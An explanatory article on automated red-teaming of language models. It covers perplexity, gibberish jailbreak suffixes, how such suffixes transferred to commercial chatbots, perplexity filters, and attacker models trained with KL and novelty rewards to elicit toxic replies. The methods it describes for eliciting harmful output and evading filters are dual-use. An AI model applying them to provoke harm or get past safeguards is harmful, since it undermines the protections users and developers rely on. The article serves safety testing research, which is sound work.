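# Low-perplexity adversarial prompts in language model testing, and the trade-off between likelihood and toxicity

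## What is a prompt's perplexity, and why do automated attacks tend to have a high one?

Perplexity is the standard measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A low-perplexity adversarial prompt is one that a language model rates as probable and that leads a language model to produce harmful text. Researchers who test models for safety became interested in such prompts because the usual automated searches return strings of word fragments and punctuation that work on the model but that nobody would type. A search that has to keep perplexity low may find less harmful output, and how much less is a separate research question.

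### From token probabilities to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

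The product shrinks with every token, so it cannot fairly compare a short text with a long one. Perplexity corrects for that by averaging. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

perplexity = exp(log perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a prompt the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05. The average negative logarithm, or log perplexity, is 1.90, and the perplexity is about 6.7. On average, each token is about as hard to predict as the roll of a die with six or seven sides. Replacing the last three tokens with ones that have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.0001 raises the log perplexity to 7.89 and the perplexity to about 2,660.

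Papers sometimes confuse perplexity with its logarithm. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) reports perplexity values as low as 0.04, which must be logarithms because perplexity is never below 1. The difference matters because adding one to the natural logarithm multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

### What the number depends on

A text's perplexity depends on the model that scores it, which need not be the target model, the one under test. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used the same rule to set a perplexity limit for each of five chat models of similar size, then tested the limits on ordinary instructions. About 3% of the instructions exceeded the limit when Falcon scored them, and 11% did when Vicuna scored them. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model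 Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) object that such scores can't be compared across models, and they count token pairs in a large body of text instead.

A text's perplexity also depends on the tokens before it. Cherepanova and Zou used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's LLaMA2 to score the same harmful sentences after two different lead-ins. The average log perplexity was 2.5 (a perplexity of about 12) after a plain request to repeat the sentence, and 0.48 (about 1.6) after a string optimised to make the model produce that sentence. Likewise, a prompt's perplexity can be quite different in the middle of a conversation than on its own.

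Perplexity is averaged over tokens to adjust for length, but a prompt's total probability still depends on how long it is. A five-token prompt with a perplexity of 30 has a probability of about 1 in 24 million, while a twenty-token prompt with a perplexity of 6.7 has a probability of about 1 in 32 quadrillion. The longer prompt is far less likely to occur, despite its lower perplexity. Using perplexity to judge which prompts are more likely to occur therefore requires comparing prompts of the same length.

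Averaging also hides short runs of improbable tokens. Suppose sixteen tokens as predictable as those of the first invented prompt precede the four tokens of the second, and those four keep their probabilities. The whole text then has a perplexity of about 22, which looks normal, but the perplexity of the worst four-token window is still 2,660. Some studies therefore score the window with the highest perplexity as well as the whole text. Jain and colleagues use windows of ten tokens, and Boreiko and colleagues use windows of eight.

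### How testers count failures

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that developers can measure or fix the faults. People first did this by hand, and much of it is now automated.

What counts as a failure depends on the kind of model. A base model has been trained only to continue text and hasn't learned to refuse, so it fails when its continuation is hateful, violent or otherwise unsafe. A refusal-trained model is a chat model whose developers have further trained it to decline harmful requests, and it fails when it complies with one. A base model can therefore produce abusive text when continuing an ordinary sentence, whereas an attack on a refusal-trained model usually has to get past a refusal.

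An automated search produces too many outputs to read one by one, so a classifier usually sorts them first. It gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the text is to be toxic or unsafe. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports both the average score and the share of outputs above 0.5. But a search can exploit the classifier's mistakes. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) used a search to maximise a neural classifier's toxicity score, and it returned text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for, so they switched to a cruder measure that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

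The other common figure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts or attempts that produce output a judge rates harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier, another language model or a simple text match, and the criterion can change the result a great deal. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an older search method against Vicuna, an open chat model. Its success rate was 25% when the model had to produce one exact harmful sentence, and 95% when any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful instruction counted. Boreiko and colleagues consider a perfect judge out of reach for now, and that alone makes success rates from different papers hard to compare.

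### Why the searches end in gibberish

Gibberish triggers predate chat models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token strings that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text comes after them. Against GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, they optimised six tokens to make racist text more probable, using only thirty hand-written racist statements as the target. Of 100 samples that GPT-2 produced after the trigger, 98 were racial or offensive and 63 were explicitly racist. Wallace and colleagues called the trigger nonsensical and left the search for grammatical triggers to later research.

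Zou and colleagues applied the approach to models trained to refuse harmful requests. They left the request unchanged and added a twenty-token suffix, optimised to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 98% with Vicuna-7B. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial models in 2023, though very unevenly. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, the success rate was 87% on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Claude 2.

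Cherepanova and Zou used the same optimiser to measure how far such strings are from natural language. Under LLaMA2-7B, the optimised strings had an average log perplexity of 11.73, compared with 11.56 for random tokens and 4.10 for readable requests to repeat a sentence. These correspond to perplexities of roughly 124,000, 105,000 and 60. A model that gave each of LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, so LLaMA2-7B finds the optimised strings less probable than a uniform guess would.

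The reason lies in the objective. Write x for the prompt and y for the output that the tester wants. The search then minimises

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

and the prompt occurs only as the condition. Its own probability, p(x), is nowhere in the formula. A good English sentence and a heap of fragments that make y equally probable therefore get exactly the same score.

Such a tie would do little harm if many of the candidate strings were readable, but almost none are. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of twenty tokens. If readable text leaves some 60 plausible options at each token, as the measurement above suggests, about 10³⁶ of those strings read as language. This estimate is crude, but the two counts differ by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, so readable strings would be rare even if it were far off. These searches also replace one token at a time, which usually spoils a readable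 sentence, so even a search that started from English would soon produce unreadable text.

The strings partly reflect real associations in the model. Those that Cherepanova and Zou optimised to produce sentences from Wikipedia often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", although the sentences themselves never did. But the strings were also brittle, and removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70% of the successful ones from working. A user who typed nearly the right string would therefore usually not get the target text.

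If gibberish also works better than readable text, a search has a further reason to favour it, and restricting the search to probable prompts must make its attacks less effective. The evidence from Cherepanova and Zou on whether gibberish works better is mixed. On LLaMA2, their optimised strings made the target text more probable than a readable request to repeat it did, for all four kinds of text they tried. On Vicuna, the readable request mostly did better. But the readable request had not been optimised, so the comparison doesn't show how well the best readable prompt would do.

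Automated searches can also find natural-looking prompts. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that worked against text classifiers and looked natural to people. When Jones and colleagues attacked text-generating models, their search often returned unnatural or gibberish prompts, but they got more natural ones by adding a reward for low log perplexity and setting the opening words by hand. Perplexity also depended on the target model. Even without that reward, prompts found against GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had a log perplexity 0.6 to 5 points lower than those found against the smaller GPT-2, with both sets scored by the larger GPT-3.

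### Probable, fluent, harmless in appearance, typical of users

A search that rewards probability doesn't necessarily produce natural or realistic prompts. Researchers use such terms loosely. Boreiko and colleagues list readability, stealthiness and human-likeness as other names for fluency, which papers often measure by perplexity. These terms cover at least four properties, and a prompt can have any one of them without the others.

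A prompt is probable if the scoring model gives it a low perplexity, and fluent if a competent reader would accept it as well-formed language. One word repeated thirty times soon becomes very easy to predict but is not fluent, while a good line of verse can be fluent and very hard to predict. Hardy and colleagues state that likelihood and fluency are different concepts, and that human-written prompts had a higher perplexity in their tests than model-generated text. Rewarding probability also does not guarantee complete sentences. Many of the prompts that Jones and colleagues print from their improved search are short runs of English words with little or no grammatical structure.

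A prompt looks harmless if a reader or classifier that sees only the prompt would not flag it. Perplexity doesn't measure this, since a common insult is both probable and fluent. Jones and colleagues therefore use separate terms in their objective to reward non-toxic prompts and natural ones. Their test for a non-toxic prompt requires every token to have a toxic probability below 0.01. Because the test checks each token separately, it passed prompts whose individual words are clean but which, read as a whole, already hint at a crime by a named politician.

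A prompt is typical of users if it is common in the user distribution, the probabilities with which real users send each possible prompt. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, and a scoring model can at best approximate it, because the model learned its probabilities mainly from documents rather than from what people type into a chat window. People misspell words, paste in error logs and change language halfway through a question, which can all raise perplexity. The model may also assign a very high probability to the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article, but hardly anyone would send that sentence to a chatbot.

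## Why would a tester prefer prompts that the model finds likely?

Testers who keep a search to probable prompts mainly want to find failures that users will actually run into. Their argument is about expected harm. Suppose users send a model N messages a day. Write p(x) for the chance that any one message is the prompt x, and h(x) for the chance that the model's reply to x is harmful. The expected number of harmful replies a day is then

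N × [p(x₁) h(x₁) + p(x₂) h(x₂) + …]

with one term for every possible prompt. Each term is a product, so a prompt that almost nobody sends adds almost nothing, however reliably it works. A search that tries only to raise h(x) can spend all its effort on terms that are close to zero.

Suppose a model receives a billion messages a day. Users send a certain plain question once in 10⁸ messages, and 2% of the replies to it are harmful. The question arrives ten times a day and produces 0.2 harmful replies a day, or one every five days. A gibberish trigger that works 90% of the time, but turns up by chance only once in 10²⁰ messages, produces 9 × 10⁻¹² harmful replies a day, or one in about 300 million years. A tester can also weight each rate by the severity of the harm, but the reply to the trigger would have to be about 22 billion times as bad as the reply to the question for the two to matter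 equally.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even a very low rate of harmful outputs can cause harm. A model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average.

However, this argument only compares individual prompts, and the harm from many rare ones can add up. A trillion different triggers, each as rare and as effective as the one above, would together produce nine harmful replies a day, far more than the plain question does. Most long messages are rare, since hardly anyone sends the same one twice. The argument also assumes that p(x) is the user distribution, which a scoring model only approximates.

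### Adaptive stress testing

Hardy and colleagues took their approach from adaptive stress testing, a method engineers developed to find likely failures of aircraft and vehicles in simulation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. In many fields, they reason, a tester can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driving system to avoid a crash. Engineers learn very little from finding such a crash, so Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure.

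The simulation runs in short time steps. At each step a learning algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and the system under test responds. The algorithm collects a reward as it goes:

- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), where x is the disturbance and s is the current state of the simulation;
- if the run ends without a failure, −d, where d is how far the run was from a failure (for aircraft, their distance at the closest point);
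- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed reward R that is zero or more.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances has the largest total. The miss distance guides the algorithm until it finds a failure. If R is far enough above −d, finding a failure takes priority over finding a probable one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* treats all failures alike, so a worse crash never makes up for a less probable path. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a later application to flight software, generally sets R to zero, so only the penalties guide the search.

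In aviation, the probabilities come from measurement. Lee and colleagues used a statistical model of how pilots fly, fitted to a large body of radar data from across the US airspace, to estimate how unusual a given turn or descent would be among real flights. Their search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the few seconds a pilot needed to respond to the first warning.

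Those 18 encounters don't mean that the system fails 18% of the time, because Lee and colleagues deliberately drew starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, and their search may have missed some near collisions. Even the most likely failure can be very unlikely. They describe one near collision, which combined a sharp turn with a fast descent, as operationally very unlikely.

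*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. The probabilities were much less well grounded than in the aviation work, because Koren and colleagues had no record of real pedestrians. They assumed that a pedestrian on average walks straight on, chose the spread around that average themselves, and penalised each action by its distance from the expected one. They left a more realistic pedestrian model to future work.

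Their results also show that a likely failure isn't always useful. In two of the three scenarios, the search made a pedestrian walk into the path of the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and concluded that these collisions gave the car's designers nothing to improve. In the third, the pedestrian more or less kept walking, and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road, a design fault with an obvious remedy. The search did not distinguish between these cases because Koren and colleagues had defined any collision as a failure.

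For language models, the prompt takes the place of the disturbance. Its probability is easier to obtain than in either of the earlier applications, because a language model computes it exactly. Hardy and colleagues score a prompt with the target model, which gives the chance that the target model would write the prompt itself. They argue that high-probability prompts matter most because they are the most likely to arise when the model continues a text. This is the right quantity for a model that writes several paragraphs on its own, since each paragraph acts as the prompt for the next. For a message from a user, it is only a substitute for the chance that a user would write it, whereas the radar data came from the pilots' own flights.

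### Can ordinary text lead to toxic output?

The expected-harm argument would matter little in practice if models failed only on strange input. The classic evidence that they also fail on ordinary text is old, and it comes from base models and early chatbots that differ greatly from today's assistants.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took about 100,000 English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It cut each sentence in half and gave the first half to five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Google's Perspective API scored their toxicity. When the first half was toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among the 25 was between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on the model. When it was not toxic, the chance was still between 0.44 and 0.60.

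A model is much more likely to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts than in a single attempt. A chance of 0.5 over 25 attempts implies an average of at least 2.7% per continuation, which is a better guide to what a single user would see. Toxic text is fairly rare online, but Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the sentences were toxic as a whole and the sample did not represent the web. Only about 22,000 of the first halves were toxic, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the beginnings of toxic sentences. A model that continues such a beginning with abuse is doing roughly what the original writer did. The classifier also made mistakes, and agreed with the researchers' own judgement on 80% of a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs.

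In the same study, Gehman and colleagues also let the models write with no prompt except the marker that opens a text, which avoids the sampling problem. GPT-2 had a 0.33 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, and for all five models the expected highest toxicity score passed 0.5 within 100 attempts. No tester chose any of the words, so the toxic text came entirely from the models' own probabilities.

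In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent two chatbots, BlenderBot (small) and TwitterBot, real comments sampled from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for abuse, and from four Reddit communities. With 4chan comments, 5.21% of all exchanges with BlenderBot and 2.68% of those with TwitterBot paired a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply. With Reddit comments, the share was between 0.45% and 1.46%.

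The BlenderBot figures for 4chan are a real example of the expected-harm sum. Toxic messages drew toxic replies about 11% of the time and non-toxic messages about 7% of the time, but non-toxic messages were two and a half times as common, so they accounted for 62% of the toxic replies. In the other nine combinations of chatbot and source, non-toxic messages produced between 38% and 48% of the toxic replies. A tester who tried only toxic messages would therefore have missed a large share of the toxic replies in every case.

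Si and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the non-toxic messages that had drawn toxic replies, so that it would generate more of them. In tests on three chatbots that had not been used to collect those messages, 3.3% to 8.3% of exchanges paired a non-toxic generated message with a toxic reply, compared with at most 0.71% for messages from a set of polite conversations. So a search can find many more failures than ordinary conversation does while still using readable messages. Whether a rate below 1% is acceptable depends on the use. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model from Google, says that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for applications.

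Angell and colleagues tested newer models, but in different experiments. They gave five refusal-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests that made no attempt to get round the refusal. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. Natural wording can therefore still produce harm, though rarely, in models that almost always refuse. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. But all of these results concern people who ask for something harmful, and current models could produce toxic text far less often after an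 innocent message.

### Filters and training data

Likely prompts might also be harder to block. A perplexity filter can in principle stop gibberish triggers while blocking few ordinary messages, because few ordinary messages have such high perplexity. But it can't stop a harmful prompt that scores the same as everyday messages without blocking those messages too. This argument assumes that the developer relies on a perplexity filter, and that the filter's scoring model roughly agrees with the one that guided the search. A filter that checks the reply for harmful content may catch a fluent attack just as easily as a garbled one.

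The other argument is that likely prompts are more useful for repairing the model. Once a search has found prompts that lead to toxic text, developers can use the toxic continuations as negative examples, which further training makes less probable. Hardy and colleagues did this with the output of their own search. Training to lower h(x) makes most sense where p(x) is high. But a training set contains only a few thousand of an astronomical number of possible prompts, so the argument depends on the model also becoming safer on similar prompts that it never saw in training. It also assumes that training on natural prompts makes the model safer in everyday use than training on gibberish would, which only an experiment can settle.

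### When an attacker chooses the prompt

Attackers look for prompts that work and then send them, so a prompt's frequency in normal use doesn't predict how often attackers will send it. The expected-harm argument doesn't account for this, because it treats p(x) as a property of users that stays fixed during testing.

The gibberish trigger that turned up once in 10²⁰ messages could become common if somebody found it with an automated search and posted it on a forum. If 1,000 people a day then pasted it into the chat window, at a 90% success rate it would produce 900 harmful replies a day, compared with 0.2 from the plain question, even though neither the model nor the trigger had changed. This is plausible, since the suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models also worked on several commercial ones. Attackers may also want output worse than an insult, which would make each success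 more harmful.

Researchers had a similar dispute about text classifiers before chatbots became the main target. Many attacks on classifiers required the altered text to look natural or stay close to the original, and some used perplexity to check this. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued that such requirements have little to do with security. Someone trying to get hate speech past a detector needs the post to get through and be understood, but it doesn't need to be well written. They also usually can't see the detector's confidence scores or query it hundreds of times. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritized fooling the detector, preserving the meaning and using few queries over making small changes and maintaining text quality, which they measured by perplexity and grammatical errors.

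They supported this with a deliberately crude attack that adds typing errors and distracting words. On a set of hateful tweets, it evaded the detector in 72.4% of cases, with about 19 queries each. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words that fit the context, succeeded in 56.8% of cases and needed about 139 queries. Another method that misspells words succeeded in 85.4%. BERT-Attack had a somewhat higher success rate than the crude attack on fake reviews and on sensitive information, but it needed several times as many queries. On one set of spam, neither got more than about 2% of messages past the detector.

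Chen and colleagues acknowledge that quality sometimes helps an attacker, since people respond better to spam and fake news that read naturally. This exception is weaker for chatbots, because a prompt that makes a chatbot misbehave usually goes only to the model and perhaps a filter, not to a human reader. An attacker can write nonsense and still receive a fluent harmful reply. However, the experiments were on classifiers, so they support this conclusion about chatbots only by analogy.

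The two camps disagree less than it may seem. *HQA-Attack* (2024), a paper on producing high-quality adversarial text, accepts that Chen and colleagues' point may be reasonable for security, and objects only to extending it to evaluation, training data and explaining model behaviour. Chen and colleagues had already separated these purposes. They describe evaluation as measuring how well a model copes with diverse user input, and they agree that small, careful changes matter in examples meant for training.

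A tester has to decide whose behaviour the test should represent. To find failures that happen when nobody is trying to cause harm, a search should favour prompts that users are likely to send, and a low-perplexity search is an attempt to do that. To test for deliberate attacks, the tester should drop the prompt's likelihood, p(x), from the objective and limit the search to the resources an attacker would have, such as the number of queries, the computing power and the access to the model. Perplexity then matters only if the developer has a filter that measures it.

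Some users want something harmful and simply ask for it. Angell and colleagues used requests of this kind. These users need no skill, only the patience to ask again, and their wording is common enough that a search for likely prompts could find it. Such a search can't find gibberish triggers, so a model that passes a low-perplexity test may still fail when someone pastes one in.

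## How is a search for harmful outputs kept to likely prompts?

Methods that keep a search to likely prompts use two numbers for each prompt x. The harm score, r(x), is usually a classifier's toxicity score, averaged over several of the target model's replies. The log probability, log p_ref(x), comes from a scoring model called the reference model. The methods combine these numbers in different ways, so they can rank the same prompts differently.

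### Discarding prompts afterwards

The simplest method is to run the search unchanged and discard every result whose perplexity is above a limit. If a share s of the results passes, the tester needs 1/s results on average for each prompt kept. After an unrestricted search over tokens, s is close to zero. The strings that Cherepanova and Zou optimised were no more probable than random tokens, so a tester could run hundreds of optimisations and keep nothing.

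Starting from likely prompts and discarding the harmless ones usually takes less work. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* to test a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. They had Gopher itself write half a million different questions from a one-line instruction. A classifier rated the chatbot's replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) offensive.

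Finding each failure takes more questions as the target model gets safer. If one question in a million draws a harmful reply, the tester has to generate and check a million questions, on average, for each failure. The classifier's mistakes also matter more, because a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

### Subtracting log perplexity from harm

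A search can avoid this waste by taking likelihood into account while it runs. The most direct way is to subtract a multiple of log perplexity from the harm score:

score(x) = r(x) − γ × log perplexity(x)

The perplexity weight γ sets how far the harm score can drop in exchange for a more probable prompt. In an invented example, candidate A has a harm score of 0.9 and a log perplexity of 6.0, B has 0.5 and 3.5, and C has 0.1 and 3.0. Their perplexities are about 403, 33 and 20.

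| Candidate | Score at γ = 0 | Score at γ = 0.25 | Score at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | −0.6 | −5.1 |
| B | 0.5 | **−0.375** | −3.0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.65 | **−2.9** |

A scores best when γ is below 0.16, B when it is between 0.16 and 0.8, and C when it is above 0.8. At γ = 1, the search selects C, which almost never causes harm, because its small advantage in perplexity outweighs a fivefold difference in harm. The formula does not determine the right γ. The switching points also depend on the classifier and the scoring model, so a γ that suits one experiment may be useless in another.

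Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, used a version of this penalty that they call a realism loss. Their search doesn't swap whole tokens. It gives each position in the prompt a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and adjusts those probabilities step by step in the direction that makes a safety classifier rate the reply less safe. If q_t(v) is the probability that position t holds token v, the realism loss is

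−Σ_t Σ_v q_t(v) × log p_ref(v | earlier tokens)

Once each position has settled on a single token, the realism loss equals −log p_ref(x), which is log perplexity times the number of tokens. The loss therefore penalizes log perplexity in a form that a gradient method can use.

Wichers and colleagues ran the search 200 times with the realism loss and 200 times without it, against a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA. Each run produced a six-token prompt. They then measured the share of prompts that were unique and drew an unsafe reply, according to a larger classifier not used in the search. When the classifier was given only the reply, the share was 12% without the realism loss and 62% with it. When it was also given the prompt, the shares were 33% and 86%. Human raters also found the prompts produced with the realism loss more coherent, though the raters were two of the authors,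 who scored 50 prompts from each method.

Here the realism loss, a likelihood term, raised harm. This is probably partly because the unrestricted search exploited its own classifier, which rated 71% of the unrestricted prompts successful, while the independent classifier rated only 33% successful. With the realism loss, the two figures were 94% and 86%. Exploitation can't be the full explanation, because the realism loss also raised the success rate on the search's own classifier. It seems to have made the search itself more effective, perhaps by steering it away from regions where small adjustments bring no improvement.

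This result is for very short prompts and a small, old model. The method used to keep prompts close to natural text also mattered. In another variant, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write the prompts and penalised changes to its weights. Only 19% of these prompts succeeded when judged on the reply alone.

### Setting a hard limit

A tester who can't choose a weight can set a limit instead, and look for the most harmful prompt below it:

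maximise r(x) subject to log perplexity(x) ≤ c

A limit on log perplexity can find prompts that no penalty would. Suppose the invented example also has a candidate D, with a harm score of 0.6 and a log perplexity of 5.0. D is a reasonable compromise because it is more harmful than B and more probable than A. But D doesn't win at any γ, because A beats it at every weight up to 0.3 and B beats it at every weight above about 0.07. With a limit of c = 5, D wins because A is excluded.

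A limit is also easier to interpret, since a tester can base it on the perplexity of real messages. However, it ignores differences between prompts on the same side of it. Prompts with log perplexities of 3.0 and 4.9 count as equally good, and a search that starts from random tokens gets no guidance on how to get below the limit. The search therefore has to start from readable text or use a penalty to get there. *DiveR-CT* (2024) builds limits into the training of an attacker model through a constrained decision process, a standard framework for maximising one quantity while keeping others within bounds.

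### Penalising distance from a reference model

The methods described so far search for one prompt at a time. Perez and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, which can write as many prompts as the tester wants. The attacker writes a question, the chatbot replies, and a classifier scores the reply. Training makes the attacker more likely to write questions that get high-scoring replies.

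An attacker trained only on harm could drift away from natural language, so the objective includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, then

KL(π ‖ p_ref) = Σ π(x) × [log π(x) − log p_ref(x)]

and training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β × KL(π ‖ p_ref)

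where β is the weight of the penalty. The bracket has two parts with different effects. The term in log p_ref(x) rewards prompts that the reference model finds probable, as a perplexity penalty does. The term in log π(x) penalises the attacker for concentrating on a few prompts, so it rewards variety. Raising β strengthens both effects together, and an experiment that varies only β can't tell them apart.

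Perez and colleagues weighted the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α, and tried α = 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. At 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as effective and varied as those in an existing dataset written by paid human adversaries. At 0.3, the chatbot gave offensive replies more than 40% of the time, about eleven times the rate for the original questions. But 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

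Those questions are fluent, so a perplexity check would not have flagged them. But they reduced coverage, since thousands of such questions amount to little more than one test. Reinforcement learning also made the attacker's questions more offensive. Up to 19% of them were offensive themselves, compared with 2.3% in the original sample and 36% of the human-written questions.

The choice of reference model also affects how strictly the search is limited to likely prompts. Perez and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker on questions that had already drawn offensive replies, then measured divergence from that fine-tuned model. The attacker therefore had to stay close to questions like those, which is a looser requirement than staying close to ordinary text.

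### Why a penalty amounts to a sampling rule

The KL penalty has an exact solution. The best possible attacker writes each prompt with probability

π\*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all prompts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

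r(x) = β × [log π\*(x) − log p_ref(x) + log Z]

Putting this into J(π), the terms in log p_ref(x) cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the attacker. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J(π) is largest when π = π\*. Maximising harm with a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as learning to sample prompts in proportion to their reference probability times exp(r/β).

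The solution also shows how β relates to the perplexity weight. For a prompt of n tokens, log p_ref(x) is −n times the log perplexity, so

log π\*(x) = [r(x) − nβ × log perplexity(x)] / β − log Z

The expression in square brackets is the earlier score, with γ = nβ. Suppose the candidates A, B and C each have ten tokens and are the only prompts available. At β = 0.025 (γ = 0.25), the ideal attacker writes B more than 99.9% of the time. At β = 0.1 (γ = 1), it writes C 73% of the time, B 27% of the time, and A almost never. The candidates rank in the same order as in the table, but the attacker sometimes writes the runner-up when the scores are close.

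But the two penalties treat length differently. The KL penalty uses the total log probability, so it penalises a twenty-token prompt twice as much as a ten-token prompt with the same perplexity. This favours short prompts even when longer ones read just as naturally.

### When the attacker repeats itself

In theory, the ideal attacker doesn't collapse onto one prompt when others score nearly as well, but training often stops far from that ideal. The attacker learns from prompts it generates itself, so a prompt that succeeds early becomes more probable, appears more often and earns more reward, while equally good prompts it hasn't generated earn none.

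In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-large to write prompts that made the larger GPT-2-xl produce toxic text. The reward they describe has one term for harm and one for differences between prompts in the same batch, but none for likelihood. With both terms, 31% of the completions were toxic, compared with under 1% when GPT-2-xl wrote without a prompt. The threshold for toxicity was low, a classifier probability of 0.1. The prompts were only partly fluent, and many repeated the same words or phrases.

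Without the diversity term, the prompts collapsed into almost nothing but the words "would" and "you", even though none of the completions were toxic. In another experiment, which searched for false statements from GPT-3, removing the term led the attacker to write the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. A perplexity penalty would not necessarily have prevented either collapse, because a repeated word soon becomes easy to predict.

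Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, tested whether a better choice of β would solve the problem. Their attacker, a small GPT-2 model, added a few words to the opening of a film review, and another GPT-2 model continued the text. No value of β did well on both the variety of the prompts and the toxicity of the continuations. Higher values gave more varied prompts but fewer toxic continuations, because a larger penalty keeps the attacker close to the reference model, which writes varied text but isn't good at provoking toxic replies.

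Novelty rewards encourage the attacker to explore by comparing each new prompt with all earlier ones, in both wording and meaning. An entropy bonus also rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many prompts. On film reviews, adding these rewards produced much more varied prompts at about the same rate of toxic continuations. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it increased both variety and harm. So earlier attackers elicited little harm partly because they explored poorly, and a tester who blamed only the likelihood penalty would overestimate how much that penalty reduces harm.

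For the models trained to follow instructions, Hong and colleagues also wanted prompts that looked as if a person had written them. They added a gibberish penalty, the probability that a separate classifier gives to the prompt being gibberish:

score = r(x) − P(x is gibberish) − β × KL penalty + entropy bonus + novelty rewards

The KL penalty wasn't enough because its weight, β, was only 0.001. Cherepanova and Zou measured a gap in log perplexity that, over twenty tokens, makes an optimised string less probable than a readable request by a factor of e¹⁵³. With such a small β, this lowers the string's score by only 0.15, which a slightly more harmful reply would offset. The estimate is rough because the perplexities come from a different scoring model.

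The entropy bonus weakens the pull of the reference model further. Leaving the novelty rewards and the gibberish penalty aside, a bonus with weight λ changes the ideal distribution to

π\*(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ)) × exp(r(x)/(β+λ))

Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.01, so the exponent on the reference probability is about 0.09. A prompt that is a billion times less probable under the reference model is then penalized by a factor of only about seven.

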